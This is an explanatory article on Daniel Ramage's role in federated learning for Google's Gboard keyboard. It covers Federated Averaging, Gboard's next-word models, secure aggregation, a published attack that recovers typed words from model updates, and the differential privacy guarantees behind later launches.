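# Daniel Ramage and federated learning in Google's Gboard keyboard

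## Federated learning and the 2018 next-word model

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays on many devices. A service provider coordinates the training without seeing the raw data. Google uses the technique in Gboard, its phone keyboard app, which suggests, completes and corrects words as people type.

Daniel Ramage helped invent federated learning and bring it into Gboard. He has worked at Google since 2011, according to his Google Research profile, *Daniel Ramage*, and an October 2026 Google Research post, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, lists him as research director. He and four colleagues introduced the technique in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). In April 2017, McMahan and Ramage announced in the Google post *Federated Learning* that Gboard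 was testing it.

### Typed text as training data

A program that predicts the next word needs examples of what people write, and the best examples are the things they type on their phones. Public text is a poor substitute because, as McMahan and colleagues point out, chat and text messages read very differently from Wikipedia and other standard collections. Typed text also needs no human labeling, since the word a user types next is the right answer. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, say that the keyboard benefits from statistics and models drawn from many users' typing.

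But people type everything else on the keyboard too, including passwords, web addresses and private messages. Removing names from the stored text gives only limited protection, since someone can combine the "anonymized" records with other data and work out who wrote them. A company that logs typing also has to store and protect it. Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018) concede in *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* that users might be uncomfortable with the practice even if the data is cleaned and access is strictly controlled.

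Any system that uploads raw keystrokes has to protect them in transit, before anyone stores them. *The Not-So-Silent Type* (2024), by the research group Citizen Lab, examined cloud-based apps for typing Chinese from nine vendors, not including Google. It reported transmission flaws in apps from eight of the nine. These flaws could expose the full contents of users' keystrokes to someone watching the network, and the report estimated that up to one billion users could be vulnerable.

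### Federated Averaging

Federated learning sends the model to the phones instead of sending the text to the server. Its basic algorithm, Federated Averaging, works in rounds. A round is one cycle in which a group of devices contributes and the shared model changes once:

1. The server selects some phones and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the weights).
2. Each phone trains the model on its own text by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of sentences, computes how to nudge each weight so that the predictions improve, applies the nudge and goes on to the next batch.
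3. Each phone sends back its model update, the difference between the weights it ended with and the weights it received.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more influence to phones that trained on more text, and adds the result to the shared model.

The number of phones whose contributions the server combines in one round is the cohort size. If $K$ phones take part in round $t$, phone $k$ has $n_k$ examples and its training ends at weights $w_{t+1}^{k}$, then the new shared model is

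$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad N = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k .$$

The formula averages the phones' finished models, which gives the same result as averaging their updates in step 4, because the fractions $n_k/N$ add up to one.

Suppose two phones take part, one with 100 sentences and the other with 300, and one of the model's weights starts the round at 0.50. Training on the first phone raises it to 0.90, and training on the second lowers it to 0.30. The first phone holds a quarter of the sentences and the second three quarters, so the server sets the new value to 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.45. A plain average would have given 0.60, raising the weight even though training on three quarters of the sentences lowered it. The server does the same calculation for every weight in the model.

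The important design choice is in step 2, where each phone takes many training steps before sending its result. In the simplest federated method, a phone computes one adjustment to the model from all its data, sends it and waits for the next round. This makes poor use of limited communication, because phones have fast processors but slow uploads, and McMahan and colleagues expected each to join only a few rounds a day. Doing more training on each phone per round reduces the number of rounds needed.

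They measured the saving by simulating more than 500,000 phones, each holding one author's posts from a set of 10 million public posts on a social network. With 200 phones in each round, the one-nudge method took 820 rounds to guess the next word correctly 10.5% of the time, while Federated Averaging took 35 rounds.

McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks and averaged their weights. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but it performed better than either one when they had started from the same weights. Federated Averaging meets this condition because every phone in a round starts from the same shared model.

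The savings depend on the data. On a digit-recognition task with the examples shuffled evenly across 100 simulated clients, the best settings cut the number of rounds from 626 to 18. When most clients held examples of only two digits, the best settings cut it from 483 to 173, and several settings were slower than the simple method. On Shakespeare's plays, divided so that each client held one character's lines, the number fell from 3,906 to 41. That was encouraging for a keyboard, because phones that each hold one person's writing look more like the Shakespeare case, though none of these experiments ran on real phones.

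### Four privacy principles

Keeping text on the phone deals with only part of what people mean by privacy. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), which Ramage co-wrote, sets out four privacy principles and credits them to a 2021 article by Bonawitz, Kairouz, McMahan and Ramage.

Data minimization means that each party, at every point in the system, gets as little information as the job allows. Examples include sending a model update instead of the text and discarding the update immediately after use. Anonymization means that a released model should not reveal anything unique to one person, and should be much the same whether or not it was trained on that person's data. Transparency and control mean that users know what data the system uses, why and how, and have a say in its use. Verifiability means that someone can check the privacy claims, ideally users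 and outside auditors as well as the provider.

A system can satisfy some of these four and fail others. A server might never see raw text and still produce a model that has memorized somebody's phone number, which would be good minimization but bad anonymization. A company might also do everything right but give outsiders no way to confirm it. Researchers still use the four as a standard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply them to Google's newest system in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*.

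### Search suggestions first

The 2017 Gboard test used federated learning to filter search suggestions, not to predict next words. Gboard sometimes suggests a web search that fits what the user is typing, and the federated model filtered out suggestions that the user would probably ignore. The phone stored the context of each suggestion and whether the user clicked on it, and the model was trained on this record. McMahan and Ramage mentioned better language models only as something they hoped for later.

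Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018), again including Ramage, reported the results in *Applied Federated Learning*. In live use, the first version raised the click rate on search suggestions by 14.52%, but it hid some suggestions that people would have clicked, so 77.11% of the clicks remained. The figures measured during training were slightly higher, with a rise of 17.40% and 88.76% of the clicks kept.

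Yang and colleagues suspected that the selection of phones for training caused part of the shortfall. To spare batteries and data plans, a phone could take part only while it was charging, idle and on an unmetered network, usually at night on Wi-Fi. It also needed at least 2 gigabytes of memory. The finished model went to phones of every kind, but cheaper phones with unreliable connections were less likely to finish a training round in time, so phones with better hardware and steadier Wi-Fi were overrepresented. Many phones in India come set to US English, and because it is evening there during the North American workday, they did much of the training in those hours for a model meant for the United States and Canada. Later versions of the infrastructure fixed the language problem. The restriction to idle, charging phones stayed, and Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* still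 describes it.

### The next-word model

In a 2018 paper with Ramage as last author, Hard and colleagues applied the same federated learning methods to next-word prediction. Gboard shows three suggestions above the keys, with the most likely one in the middle. After "I love you", it might suggest "too", "and" and "so much".

Until then the suggestions had come from an n-gram model, essentially a large table of word sequences up to five words long. The model looked up the longest sequence that matched what the user had just typed and suggested the words that most often followed it. The English table held 1.25 million sequences drawn from a vocabulary of 164,000 words, and smaller tables built from the user's history, contacts and email supplemented it.

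The replacement was a recurrent neural network, which processes a sentence word by word and carries forward a running summary, so there is no fixed limit on how far back it can draw. It had to be small because users expect a keyboard to respond within about 20 milliseconds, even on cheap phones. Hard and colleagues limited the vocabulary to 10,000 words and chose a smaller variant of the LSTM, a standard recurrent design. An ordinary LSTM has one gate that sets how much old information to keep and another that sets how much new information to admit. The smaller variant uses a single gate for both, so that keeping 70% of the old means admitting 30% of the new. This saves a quarter of the parameters in each cell. The whole network had 1.4 million parameters, more than two thirds of them in the table that turns words into numbers. It took up 1.4 megabytes when compressed for delivery to phones.

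The model trained on text cached on the phones. A phone could join only if it was in North America, ran Gboard in US English, had 2 gigabytes of memory, and was idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Each round closed once the server had received between 100 and 500 updates. The server then applied the average update with momentum, which carried over part of the movement from earlier rounds and shortened the training.

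The model converged after 3,000 rounds, in which 1.5 million phones processed 600 million sentences. This took four to five days, or roughly one round every two minutes. The 1.5 million figure may count contributions rather than distinct phones, since it equals 3,000 rounds of 500 phones, the top of the range for cohort size.

For comparison, Hard and colleagues trained an identical network the conventional way, on a server. Its text came from users who had opted in to sharing snippets of what they typed in Google's own apps. Google cut the snippets to a few words and removed identifying information. The server-based network trained on about 7.5 billion sentences averaging 4.1 words. This was over twelve times as many sentences as the federated network used, but they were shorter and came from a narrower set of apps. Social media apps supplied 16% of the text on the phones but do not appear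 in the breakdown of the server logs.

### Results

The main measure was recall, the share of words that the model predicted correctly. Top-1 recall counts only the middle suggestion and top-3 recall counts all three. For live use, the researchers divided correct predictions by the number of times Gboard displayed suggestions, which gives lower figures, partly because people often open the keyboard and type nothing. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, which the paper gives for the tests on phones and in live use.

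| Test | N-gram model | Server-trained network | Federated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 recall, server logs | 13.0% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Top-1 recall, text on phones | 12.5 ± 0.2% | 15.0 ± 0.5% | 15.8 ± 0.3% |
| Top-1 recall, live use | 5.24 ± 0.02% | 5.76 ± 0.03% | 5.82 ± 0.03% |
| Top-3 recall, live use | 11.05 ± 0.03% | 13.63 ± 0.04% | 13.75 ± 0.03% |
| Click rate, live use | 2.13 ± 0.03% | 2.36 ± 0.03% | 2.35 ± 0.03% |

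The federated network outperformed the n-gram model in every row. In live use, its top-1 recall was 11% higher in relative terms and people clicked its suggestions 10% more often, even though the n-gram model had a vocabulary sixteen times as large and had access to the user's history and contacts. Most of that improvement came from using a neural network, not from federated learning. The server-trained network achieved 0.52 of the 0.58 percentage points gained in live top-1 recall.

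Federated training itself added little accuracy. The largest gap between the two networks is the federated network's 0.8-point lead on phone text, where the confidence intervals just touch. They also touch for live top-1 recall, where its lead is 0.06 points. Its 0.12-point lead in live top-3 recall exceeds the margins of error, so that difference is probably real, but the click rates are the same to within the error.

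The source of the small lead is also unclear. Each network did best on the kind of text it had trained on, with the server-trained network slightly ahead on the logs and the federated one ahead on the phones. Hard and colleagues count this in favor of federated learning, since it gave them access to longer and more representative text than they could have logged. That is a fair argument for using the method, but the difference in text means that the experiment compares two datasets as much as two ways of training. The optimizers also differed, with momentum used only on the federated side, and Hard and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "not exactly apples to apples". A clean test would require training the server network on the same phone text, but federated learning is designed to avoid collecting that text.

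The result was still strong, because Google trained a next-word model that performed about as well as its server-trained one in under a week, on users' own phones, without collecting the text it learned from. The evidence covers one small network in one variety of English, and does not show whether phones could train much larger models.

### Trust in the server

Of the four principles, the 2018 system did well on data minimization and much less well on the rest. Text stayed on the phone, and the server processed updates in memory and discarded them after adding them to the total. The system had no formal guarantee of anonymization, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 review that this was true of federated learning from 2017 to 2020. The design did not yet include differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a model. Users could decline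 to take part and, with effort, could inspect the software on their own phones, but they could not verify what the server did.

That last gap matters because a model update can reveal what a user typed. McMahan and colleagues noted in 2016 that in the simplest language models, the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words the user has typed. Updates from larger networks are harder to interpret but can still reveal this information. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered typed words with high accuracy in attacks on Gboard's next-word model. A cryptographic remedy, secure aggregation, had been proposed, and in April 2017 McMahan and Ramage expected to deploy it "in the near future", but the 2018 next-word model did not use it. Hard and colleagues argued that their procedure was still preferable to server training because the server never received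 anyone's text, but they acknowledged that it required "users to trust that the aggregation server will not scrutinize individual weight uploads".

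## The 2019 production system and who could see a phone's update

The next-word model ran on a training service that Google had built for phone apps in general. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019), which Ramage wrote with thirteen others, describes this service after more than a year in production. Most of the paper is about completing useful training rounds when phones can drop out at any time. The service's design also determines who can see the update each phone sends, and outside researchers later made this their main complaint.

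### One round

When a phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, Android starts the training software, which tells the server that the phone is available.

The first phase is selection. Tens of thousands of phones may check in during the same period, and the server picks a few hundred at random and tells the others when to try again. The phase ends when enough phones have joined or time runs out. If time runs out, the round goes ahead only if a set minimum number of phones have joined.

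In the configuration phase, the server sends the chosen phones the current model and a plan that specifies which examples to use, how to divide them into batches and how many passes to make over them. The phones then train. A phone abandons the work if it stops being idle, for example because its owner picks it up.

During reporting, the phones send back their updates and the server adds each one to a running total as it arrives. If enough phones report in time, the server changes the shared model. Otherwise it drops the round and leaves the model unchanged. It ignores phones that report too late.

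The server also controls when phones check in, which Bonawitz and colleagues call pace steering. If few phones can train a model, the server gives them similar return times so that enough are present for a round. If millions can, it spreads the times out to keep too many from connecting at once, and has phones connect only as often as the scheduled work requires. It also adjusts for the time of day.

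### Why phones work in step

Bonawitz and colleagues chose synchronous rounds, in which the server waits for updates from a group of phones, over applying each phone's update on arrival. They did so partly because training in data centers was moving the same way and Federated Averaging already used synchronous rounds, and partly for privacy. Secure aggregation and differential privacy both need a fixed group of phones whose updates the server combines before using them, because an update applied by itself can't be concealed among others. To reduce the waiting, the server recruits phones for the next round while those in the current round are still training.

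The server combined updates in memory and wrote nothing to permanent storage until it had the total for the whole round. This was faster, and it left no log of individual updates for an intruder in the data center to steal. However, a crash could lose some phones' work or force the server to restart the round.

The server did not store each phone's update, but it could still read the updates while adding them up. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the old server "could directly access client uploads".

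### Selecting 650 phones to get 500 updates

In 2019 the service handled about 10 million active devices a day across several apps, with up to 10,000 taking part at once. For most models a few hundred updates per round were enough, and larger cohorts had diminishing returns. In a mostly American population, four times as many phones took part at the nighttime peak as at the quietest hour.

On average, between 6% and 10% of the selected phones dropped out because of errors, network failures or changes in eligibility. To make up for this, and to avoid waiting for the slowest phones, the server typically selected 130% of the number it needed.

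Suppose the target is 500 phones, so the server selects 650. Of these, 39 to 65 drop out, leaving 585 to 611 that could finish. The server needs only 500, so it has no use for the last 85 to 111.

Bonawitz and colleagues also published a log of about 1.5 million training sessions for one group of phones. The server accepted the result in 75% of the sessions. In 22%, the phone finished training but reported after the round had closed, and in 2% something interrupted the training.

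Most of the 22% reflects the planned surplus rather than failures. A server that selects 650 phones to get 500 results can accept results from at most 77% of them, and the logged 75% is close to that limit. The server still did not use the results from more than a fifth of the phones that completed their training.

### Testing on text that engineers cannot read

The training examples were on other people's phones, so engineers could not look through them when something went wrong, as they could when training a model in a data center. They therefore began with proxy data, which resembles the real data in form but comes from somewhere else, such as Wikipedia text in place of typed messages. They chose initial settings by running the phone software on simulated devices in the cloud, and sometimes trained a first version of the model on the proxy data.

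Before a training task could reach real phones, other engineers had to review its code, its tests had to succeed in simulation, and its use of memory and other resources had to stay within safe limits. It also had to run on every version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, that it was meant to support, because some phones had versions many months old.

The server sent phones evaluation tasks to measure how well a model predicted what people really typed, which proxy data cannot show. The phones tested the model on examples held back from training and returned only the scores. In *Federated Analytics*, Ramage and Mazzocchi (2020) described using federated methods to compute counts and rates as well, often without machine learning.

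To find faults, engineers studied logs that recorded what each phone had done but not the typed text. The likely cause was the network if a phone finished training but failed to upload, and the model if it failed right after starting to train. Engineers also found from the logs that some phones were training when they should not have been, and that phones dropped out much more often than expected.

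### Whose phones took part

Federated Averaging assumes that every phone is equally likely to join a round and finish it. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that this was not true of their system. The limits on memory, charging and network access still applied, and phones also needed a recent version of Android. Most people in some countries can rarely use an unmetered network.

They tested each finished model in live use before releasing it, and expected the test to show whether the wrong mix of phones had produced a worse model. They had not seen a problem so far, but said this could depend on the app and its users.

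That check can miss harm to a minority of users. If a new model makes predictions 1% better for 90% of users and 5% worse for the other 10%, the average still improves by 0.4%. Finding the loss would require separate results for people whose phones seldom train, such as those with older phones or no Wi-Fi. There was some reason for concern, since Yang and colleagues had already suspected that the selection of phones hurt Gboard's search suggestions. In a later training run that Daly and colleagues describe, fewer than a quarter of the available phones contributed.

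### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the total of the phones' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), which Ramage co-wrote, describes a way to reveal only that total to the server. Each pair of phones shares a secret random number. One phone adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

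In this example, three phones each hold one small number. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock wraps around at 12.

| Phone | True value | Secret numbers applied | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +40, +71 | 14 |
| B | 5 | −40, +18 | 83 |
| C | 9 | −71, −18 | 20 |

The server adds 14, 83 and 20 and gets 117, which wraps around to 17, the sum of 3, 5 and 9. The numbers it received look random. A real update contains a value for every weight in the model, so each pair of phones agrees on one short secret and expands it into a long list of random-looking numbers.

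If phone C disconnects before sending its number, the secrets it shared with A and B no longer cancel. The phones prepare for this by splitting their secrets into pieces and giving the pieces to one another. If C disconnects, the others send the server enough pieces to work out what to remove from the total.

This creates a new danger, because C's number might only be late. If it then arrived, the server could strip off the masks and read C's value. So each phone $u$ adds a second mask of its own, $b_u$, and sends

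$$y_u = x_u + b_u + \sum_{v} p_{u,v} \pmod R, \qquad p_{u,v} = -p_{v,u},$$

where $x_u$ is its true value, $p_{u,v}$ is the mask it shares with phone $v$, and $R$ is the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. The other phones will help to remove either $u$'s shared masks or its own mask, but never both, so something always covers $x_u$.

The production version has four steps:

1. The phones exchange public keys through the server, which lets each pair derive a shared secret.
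2. Each phone splits the secrets behind its masks into encrypted pieces and sends them to the others through the server. A phone that drops out during these first two steps is left out of the total.
3. The phones upload their masked updates and the server adds them up. From here on, every phone that has uploaded counts toward the total, even if it disconnects.
4. The phones that remain send the pieces the server needs to unmask the total. If too few remain, the whole attempt fails.

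The protocol protects against an honest-but-curious server, one that follows the rules but tries to learn from the data it receives. It is weaker against a dishonest server, which could substitute its own keys because phones cannot check one another's identity and depend on the server to pass on the right ones. The 2016 paper calls this risk tolerable because the code for the key exchange is small enough for the public to audit, and someone who breaks into the server after the exchange gains nothing.

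Overhead was a bigger obstacle in practice. Every phone shares a secret with every other, so 100 phones form 4,950 pairs and 500 phones form 124,750. Several kinds of overhead, above all the server's computation, grow with the square of the group size. This growth limited a secure sum to hundreds of phones.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore divided large rounds into groups, ran the protocol within each group and added the group totals without it. Five groups of 100 phones need 24,750 pairs, compared with 124,750 for a single group of 500. But the server then receives five subtotals, and each phone's update is combined with at most 99 others instead of 499. Engineers set a minimum group size for each task.

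Secure aggregation was also optional. Bonawitz and colleagues write in their introduction that it makes single updates "uninspectable", but their detailed description presents it as a feature a task could switch on. They declined to state specific privacy guarantees, saying that these depend on the application and how it uses the available tools. That is reasonable for a platform that serves many apps, but Gboard users could not tell from the paper which protections covered their own typing.

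### Recovering typed words from an update

Suliman and Leith tested what an honest-but-curious server could learn from a single phone's update when secure aggregation was off. They assumed that the server had the model's design, its weights before training and its weights after one user's phone had trained it, as a server running ordinary federated learning does.

They extracted the next-word model from the Gboard app and trained it on American English text messages, in sets of 16 to 256 four-word sentences. They then tried to recover the messages from the change in the model. Training on a word makes the model more likely to predict it, so the update can reveal which words were in the messages. They used the updated model's predictions to help put the words in order.

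Suliman and Leith present their scores in charts and give no single success rate. Word recovery stayed high for every dataset size and training length they tried. Recovering whole sentences was harder. It worked better as the phone made more passes over its text, in tests of 50, 100 and 1,000 passes. It worked well only some of the time after a single pass.

Training in small batches, one possible defense, left word recovery almost unchanged. Another, adding random noise on the phone, helped only when there was enough noise to make the model considerably worse. In differential privacy, the server usually adds the noise after the updates arrive, so the noise doesn't hide an update from the server.

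The attack recovers only words in the model's dictionary of 9,502 entries, so unusual names and slang stay hidden. Suliman and Leith generated the updates themselves rather than intercepting them from real users. Their experiment is good evidence that Google's server could have recovered much of what people typed, but not that anyone at Google did so.

### Google's safeguards

Zhang and colleagues described Google's position in June 2023, though they do not mention the attack. A team separate from Gboard runs the training service, which does not log individual updates or give anyone access to them. Google enforces this with access lists, code review and a rule that sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. Authorized engineers can see the model only after the service has combined a round's updates.

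These controls address the risk from insiders and later intruders. A Gboard engineer who wanted to repeat Suliman and Leith's attack on a real user would have no update to work with, and a thief would find none in storage. But the controls do not stop the service from reading an update as it arrives, and users have to take Google's word that the controls work.

Secure aggregation counters the attack more directly because it hides the individual updates that the attack needs. Zhang and colleagues say that even the service cannot see an individual update if Google has switched the protocol on and carried out the key exchange correctly. Suliman and Leith reported in 2022 that Gboard did not use secure aggregation. By June 2023, Google had launched it for a small English model that helps decide when to correct individual keystrokes, with no loss of quality.

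Secure aggregation reduces how much users must trust Google, even when Google runs both the server and the system that authenticates the keys. Suliman and Leith argue that it adds no security in that case, because users must still trust Google to be honest. But their own attack requires only that Google inspect what its server receives, while defeating secure aggregation would require Google to break its own protocol.

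In a follow-up paper, *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, Suliman, Leith and Halimi (2023) ran the word-recovery attack on the sum of many simulated phones' updates. Adding more phones gave almost no extra protection with Gboard's model design, but it did weaken the attack when they removed one component from the model's final layer.

A word recovered from a sum is much less revealing, however, because the server learns that someone in the group typed it but not who. The 2016 paper claimed no more protection than this. If hundreds of people contribute, a list of dictionary words that at least one of them used reveals little about any individual.

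That defense depends on the server not being able to single people out, and the two sides give different accounts of whether it can. Suliman and colleagues recorded the traffic from a Pixel phone and found that Gboard reported its training activity to Google alongside persistent device identifiers. Suliman (2026) adds in *A Study of Privacy Preservation in Machine Learning Systems* that these reports reveal which device joined which round. Zhang and colleagues say that the training team's logs contain no persistent identifiers. Both accounts could be true if Google removes the identifiers after they arrive, but outsiders can observe only what the phone sends.

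Suliman also asks what federated learning adds if users have to trust the server anyway. Google could instead collect the raw text, hold it briefly in memory, train on it and delete it. This is a strong objection if there is no secure aggregation, since his attack recovers much of the text from the update. The two approaches differ once secure aggregation is used, because a server that holds raw text can read each person's messages without breaking any protocol.

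Google prioritized differential privacy for Gboard's language models because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, many more people can examine a released model than can reach the isolated server. It did not launch a language model that also used secure aggregation until June 2023.

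## Training keyboard models with differential privacy, 2022 to 2024

Keeping text on phones and hiding updates from the server protect people's data during training. But the finished model, which Google sends to millions of phones, can still memorize something that only one person typed, such as a phone number. In 2022 Google began launching Gboard models with a formal guarantee of differential privacy to limit this risk.

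Ramage co-wrote the June 2023 white paper by Zhang and colleagues and an early paper on the method, *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017). The most detailed account of the method's use in Gboard is *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), by Xu, Zhang and colleagues. Ramage is not a co-author, but they thank him for leadership support.

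### The guarantee

Imagine training a model twice, once with a person's data and once without it. Training includes random noise, so each version of the data could lead to many different models, some more probable than others. Differential privacy requires the two sets of probabilities to be close. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data and any set $S$ of possible models,

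$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

One person's data can make any outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions to this limit, and Google sets it to $10^{-10}$ for Gboard.

In user-level differential privacy, "one person's data" means everything the person typed rather than a single sentence. McMahan and colleagues chose this definition because one user may supply thousands of examples and type the same secret several times.

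Google also reports privacy loss as zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which uses a single number ρ. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, define it by the condition

$$D_{\alpha}(M(D)\,\|\,M(D')) \le \rho\alpha \quad \text{for all } \alpha > 1,$$

where $D_\alpha$, the Rényi divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A smaller ρ means stronger protection. They also prove a conversion:

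$$\varepsilon \le \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)} .$$

Google's first model with such a guarantee had ρ = 0.81. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ln(1/δ) is about 23.03, so ε is at most 0.81 + 2√(0.81 × 23.03), or about 9.4. A more exact calculation gives 8.9, the figure Xu and Zhang (2024) report in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*.

An ε of 8.9 allows one person's data to make an outcome up to about 7,300 times as likely. How much protection that gives depends on what an attacker wants to know. If someone typed a random ten-digit number, a blind guess has a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right, and access to the model can raise this to at most about 1 in 1.4 million. But if the attacker only wants to know whether that person's data was in the training set, and starts out thinking both answers equally likely, the guarantee allows the odds to rise to about 7,300 to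 1, which is near certainty.

In Gboard the guarantee applies to each device. For a group of $k$ devices, ρ becomes $k^2\rho$, so someone who contributes from two phones has a ρ of 3.24 instead of 0.81. For the same reason, the guarantee is weaker for a secret that several people type.

### Why random selection failed on phones

McMahan and colleagues showed that a next-word model could have user-level differential privacy without losing accuracy. In each round of training on a public dataset of 763,430 users, they picked users at random, shrank any update that was too large and added noise to the average. With ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the model reached 17.5% accuracy, the same as with ordinary training. Private training needed about 60 times as much computation, mainly because each round used about 5,000 users instead of 100.

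The random choice is essential to that result. If an attacker doesn't know whether someone took part in a round, the round reveals less about that person, so the server can add less noise. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* that the noise can shrink in proportion to the share of the data each round uses.

Google could not choose phones at random because it has little control over which ones are available at any time. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) gives the example of a round that needs 1,000 phones when only 1,000 are available. The server has to use them all, so the selection is not random. Starting in 2020, Google used the older method on phones and tested the model for memorization, but it could not give a meaningful formal privacy guarantee.

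### Clipping and correlated noise

DP-FTRL, which Kairouz and colleagues introduced, gives a privacy guarantee that holds whatever order the phones arrive in. Each phone first measures the overall size of its update and, if it exceeds a limit called the clip norm, scales the whole update down to that limit. The server then adds noise in proportion to the clip norm. For British English, Xu and colleagues chose a clip norm of 5 and a noise multiplier of 7, so the noise added to each weight's total has a standard deviation of 35. Dividing the total by the number of phones, 6,500, reduces this to about 0.005.

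They also tried adaptive clipping, which adjusts the limit during training to match the typical size of an update. It failed on the German model, which made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. Elsewhere, a fixed limit worked as well or slightly better, so they used adaptive clipping mainly in small trial runs to choose that limit.

DP-FTRL differs from the older method in how it adds noise. The current model depends on the running sum of all updates, so errors in that sum matter more than errors in any single round. If the server added fresh noise every round, the sum after 2,000 rounds would contain 2,000 doses. DP-FTRL instead groups the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds one dose to each block's total. After seven rounds, the server combines the blocks for rounds 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so the sum contains three doses of noise instead of seven. After 2,000 rounds, it combines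 six blocks, so the sum contains six doses.

The drawback is that each update now affects up to 11 blocks, ranging from its own round to a block of 1,024 rounds. To give a phone that takes part once the same protection, the noise for each block needs 11 times the variance. The total noise variance after 2,000 rounds is then 6 × 11 = 66 units, still far below 2,000. McMahan and Thakurta describe this noise as negatively correlated, because the server adds noise in one round and subtracts it in a later one.

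In benchmark tests by Kairouz and colleagues, DP-FTRL beat the version of the older method without random selection at every privacy level. With somewhat more computation, it also matched the version with random selection.

### Limiting how often a phone contributes

A phone that contributes repeatedly reveals more about its owner. The privacy calculation therefore depends on how many rounds one phone can join, called the maximum participations, and the fewest rounds between two of its contributions, called the minimum separation. A timer on the phone keeps it from rejoining too soon. For the first Spanish model, Google set the timer to 24 hours and trained for 2,000 rounds over six days, which gave a minimum separation of 313 rounds.

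The separation between a phone's contributions matters because it affects whether they fall in the same block. If two contributions fall in different blocks, their privacy losses add up. If they fall in the same block, the phone can change that block's total by twice as much, and the privacy loss is four times that of one contribution. Kairouz and colleagues overlooked such repeats in the first published version of their paper and later corrected the calculation.

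The US English model of June 2023, for example, was trained with a noise multiplier of 7, so one contribution to one block adds 1/(2 × 7²), or 1/98, to ρ. Training lasted 1,360 rounds, and a phone could take part twice, at least 622 rounds apart. Each contribution is the phone's only one in ten blocks, which range in length from 1 to 512 rounds, so the two contributions add 20/98. Both can fall in the block for rounds 1 to 1,024, which adds another 4/98. The total is 24/98, or about 0.245, which agrees with the 0.25 that Xu and colleagues report.

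They also found that using more phones per round could strengthen the guarantee. When they raised the number of phones per round from 500 to 6,500 and the noise multiplier from 0.54 to 7, the noise became 13 times as large relative to what one phone could contribute, but the noise in the average stayed almost unchanged. Accuracy stayed similar or improved slightly in their tests.

However, large cohorts use up the available phones faster. Spain has an estimated 4.21 million eligible phones, which at 6,500 per round last about 647 rounds before one has to contribute again. One million phones last only about 153 rounds. Over 3,000 rounds, each phone in the smaller population might contribute about 20 times, compared with about five in the larger one. Small language communities therefore tend to get weaker privacy guarantees, as these next-word models from Xu and colleagues show.

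| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Minimum separation | Maximum participations | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 54 | 8 | 1.86 |
| German, Germany | 3.24 million | 930 | 212 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 526 | 3 | 0.35 |
| English, India | 7.72 million | 1,290 | 170 | 6 | 1.14 |
| English, United States | 13 million | 2,800 | 371 | 7 | 1.31 |
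| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 909 | 3 | 0.45 |

The Brazilian model trained for almost seven times as many rounds as the Portuguese one, yet its ρ was a quarter as large. Population is not the only factor. India had more than twice as many phones as Germany but a weaker guarantee, because its minimum separation was only 170 rounds, out of a possible 1,187 or so. Xu and colleagues say that only a few of their models came close to the maximum separation, because population and training speed are hard to predict.

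### The launches

The Spanish model with ρ = 0.81 launched in February 2022. McMahan and Thakurta believed it was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced formal privacy guarantee. By mid-2023, Google had launched more than twenty Gboard language models with ρ between 0.2 and 2, and it required differential privacy for all new ones.

In five European countries, models trained with differential privacy replaced n-gram models and raised the accuracy of suggestions by 7.7% to 12.5%, though much of this gain probably came from switching to neural networks. The US English model is a better test of how differential privacy affects performance, because it replaced a neural network trained without it. The new model's accuracy was 0.11% higher, and users picked its suggestions 0.39% less often.

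In June 2023 Google launched a new US English model that combined differential privacy with secure aggregation. Its ρ was 0.25, down from 1.31, with no loss of quality. Google had halved the number of rounds and lengthened the timer from 48 to 144 hours, which cut the maximum number of times a device could take part from seven to two. Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to better pretraining and tighter limits on participation. Secure aggregation doesn't explain it, because it hides updates from the server but does not reduce what the finished model can reveal.

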